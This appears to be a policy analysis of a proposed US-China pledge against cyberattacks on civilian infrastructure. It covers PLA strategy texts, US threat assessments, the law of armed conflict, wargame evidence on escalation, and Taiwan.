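The Chinese government does not officially acknowledge that the PLA has an offensive hacking force, so outsiders study the textbooks used in PLA academies, the best known of which is *The Science of Military Strategy*. Dozens of senior officers spent several years writing and vetting the 2013 edition, published by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, according to Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*. The PLA's National Defense University has its own version, with editions in 2017 and 2020. Senior officers use the 2020 edition as a study reference, according to the introduction to a translated chapter, *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020). Thorne and Haver's *From Coercion to Invasion* cautions that none of these books is official doctrine. Specialists still think they reflect how the PLA's ideas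 are changing.

The 2017 and 2020 editions of the textbooks list civilian information systems for energy and transport among the "major targets" of network warfare. In a 2016 article that carries less weight than the textbooks, a writer affiliated with the Academy of Military Science suggested "short-period large-scale blackouts in important enemy cities" as a form of *weishe*. Official translations render that word as "deterrence", but it also covers forcing an opponent to give in.

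Thorne and Haver find that Chinese strategists put great emphasis on striking first, so that the enemy can't see or communicate properly. A 2006 textbook on campaigns treats this "information dominance" as essential for controlling the air and sea, so these attacks would come early in a landing on Taiwan or a blockade. Chinese sources differ somewhat on how much to emphasise attack. The 2013 edition treats defence as the main consideration, and some Chinese researchers think the enthusiasm for attacking cooled after 2008. But according to the 2017 edition, even defence depends on offensive operations.

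PLA writers also treat peacetime and wartime hacking as continuous. According to the 2013 edition, a hacker can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key. Two PLA authors quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham argue that the law of armed conflict is hard to apply online because intruders plant back doors early, which makes it hard to say when a war began. An officer trained on these ideas might not see "peacetime" as a meaningful limit. Kania doubts that Chinese diplomatic commitments will be credible unless the PLA's thinking changes.

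These texts are poor evidence of what Xi would order in a particular crisis, and the latest is six years old. American planning has been similar in some ways. A secret 2012 directive told US agencies to identify foreign targets "of national importance" and build the means to attack them. But Buchanan and Cunningham found that the US had paid more attention than China to the danger that a government might mistake spying for preparation to attack. According to the 2013 edition, hacking for reconnaissance is unlikely to cause a crisis.

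### What access to American utilities might be for

American intelligence agencies think China could attack infrastructure to keep the United States out of a war or slow its response. They wrote in their 2025 threat assessment, quoted by the news site MeriTalk, that if Beijing thought a major conflict was imminent, it might use such attacks to hamper American decisions, interfere with troop deployments and cause "societal panic". Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said in The Cipher Brief that the hackers wanted to hold up supplies to Taiwan, and that people without power, telephones or groceries would have little enthusiasm for a war. He added that preparing these attacks gave Xi the option, and was separate from deciding to invade.

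In their 2026 assessment, US intelligence agencies wrote that if the United States intervened over Taiwan, it would probably suffer "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week on the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment*. In an earlier report, the Pentagon expected "localized, temporary disruptions", according to The Cipher Brief's *Defense Department Report Highlights Cyber Threat from China*. The agencies also judged in 2026 that Beijing was not planning to invade in 2027 and would probably keep working towards unification "short of conflict", according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). If so, exercises and inspections are more likely to test a pledge than an invasion is.

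Some scholars doubt that cyberattacks would achieve what Beijing wants in a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that hacking American forces would appeal to Beijing but argues that it could achieve only a limited amount. Segal, in *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, warns that disruptive attacks meant as a signal could provoke a military response. People who lost their water supply might demand a war they had opposed.

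China may also want the access partly to deter American hackers from shutting down its own grid. Thorne and Haver note that most of the Chinese texts they reviewed discuss cyber deterrence only as a way to prevent or answer cyberattacks. If this is part of China's motive, a mutual pledge would offer it some of the same protection. But the reported Chinese remarks in Geneva in December 2024 fit the American interpretation better, because they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

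### What the law of war would still forbid

If the pledge lapsed, the law of armed conflict would still apply, whether or not anyone had declared war. An attacker may attack only military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and whose loss would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with that advantage. Hospitals have special protection, and nobody may cut off drinking water to deprive civilians of it. A Chinese hacker would therefore have no lawful reason to stop the pumps at an ordinary city waterworks.

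A power grid is often different because armies use it too. If a substation supplies both a naval base and a town, it can be a lawful target, although the attacker must weigh the harm to the town. In 1999 NATO aircraft dropped carbon fibres on Serbian power installations to short-circuit them. But in March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The court alleged that even where a power plant might have been a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

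Many of these rules restrict "attacks", and governments disagree about whether that word covers a hacking operation that switches a system off without physically damaging it. A commander could argue that a reversible blackout is not an attack. A pledge that continued in wartime and prohibited any loss of essential services would remove that argument. But it would also forbid some blackouts that the law permits, so both militaries would probably resist it. They might accept a wartime rule that covered only hospitals, drinking water and nuclear reactors.

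### Do cyberattacks make a crisis worse?

The United States and China have not fought each other since they built up their hacking forces, so researchers rely on war games, surveys and other countries' conflicts. CFR's *What War Games Tell Us* reviews six war games played between 2011 and 2016, with different adversaries, players and levels of crisis. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already caused destruction. They feared escalation so much that they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack.

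In a crisis simulation described by The Monkey Cage (2018), authoritarian governments used cyber operations 35 percent of the time and democracies 18 percent. Players generally preferred to try military, economic or diplomatic measures first. Buchanan and Cunningham also cite a survey experiment in which Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with identical effects.

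Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can be an "offramp", giving leaders a way to respond without using military force. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (2022) expresses doubt that they would do so in a Taiwan crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, offer a way to reconcile these positions, arguing that hacking can either relieve pressure or push countries towards war, depending on the political situation.

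This research offers some hope that a pledge would hold during exercises or a quarantine. But players in a wargame don't lose real ships or cities, and most of the evidence comes from American participants. In the games CFR reviewed, players also began using cyberattacks after conventional fighting started, which is when a peacetime pledge would lapse.

Real conflicts suggest that a government may gain less from cyberattacks than it expects. Russia used cyberattacks to cut power to hundreds of thousands of people in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. But the all-out cyberwar that many expected after its full-scale invasion in 2022 never came, according to CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*. In April 2022, hackers got into a company that supplied electricity to two million Ukrainians, but defenders stopped them before they caused any damage, according to *The Cyber Escalation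 Fallacy*. A Cato Institute analysis of cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 found that attacks neither led to more attacks nor deterred them.

The war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide to a war over Taiwan. Russia could cut Ukraine's power with missiles when hacking failed. Chinese missile strikes on the American mainland would risk nuclear war, so hacking might be the only means of slowing mobilisation there that Beijing would be willing to use. A Chinese commander could therefore value access to the networks of American ports and utilities more than Russia's experience would suggest.

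### Taiwan's own infrastructure

Chinese hackers would probably attack Taiwan before the United States. Thorne and Haver expect a war to disrupt the island's telephones, power and transport. In 2020 attackers encrypted and deleted files at CPC, Taiwan's state-owned energy company, and disrupted payments at its petrol stations. Some evidence suggests they never asked for a ransom. American prosecutors loosely linked the attackers to China's Ministry of State Security. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, attack traffic against government sites reportedly reached 23 times the previous daily record, but did little damage. Analysts thought patriotic volunteers were probably responsible.

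A pledge not to attack "each other's" infrastructure would not cover attacks on Taiwan's, but a promise to protect civilians "anywhere" would. Even if Beijing called the conflict an internal matter, the law of war would prohibit deliberate attacks on Taiwanese civilians, because its basic protections also apply in civil wars.

When signing, Washington could declare that it would withdraw if China cut off essential services in Taiwan. This would make it harder for Beijing to treat the pledge as permission to do so, but China could respond with its own condition, such as an end to American arms sales to the island. To avoid that, the United States would have to offer China a similar right to withdraw, limited to cases where cyberattacks cut off essential services to civilians.

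### What a broken pledge could still achieve

Sceptics have a strong case against a pledge that only prohibits attacks in peacetime. It would forbid blackouts when neither country has much reason to cause one, then lapse in a crisis, when military officers would most want to cause one. Both governments would still have malware implanted in each other's infrastructure, so they would have almost the same choices in a crisis as they have now.

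A pledge that also banned presence in control systems would be more useful, even if one side later broke it. Cyberattacks take preparation, as Buchanan and Cunningham point out, so hackers who had actually left the water and power systems might need months to get back in. The crisis could be over by then, although AI could shorten the delay. Leaders would also feel less pressure to use their access before defenders removed it.

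The ban might make a president react more angrily if American engineers found a Chinese implant in a water plant during a blockade, because the implant would be a broken promise as well as a possible weapon. Washington would need a quick way to ask Beijing about it. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, in 2020 the United States had a dedicated three-level system for discussing cyber incidents with Russia, including a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, but with China it had only the 2015 cybercrime hotline and a general defence line set up in 2008. Responsible Statecraft's *Risks are higher than ever for US- China cyber war* argues that any agreement should come with channels for routine incidents as well as crises. Officials who had already used such a line to discuss minor intrusions would know whom to call about the implant.
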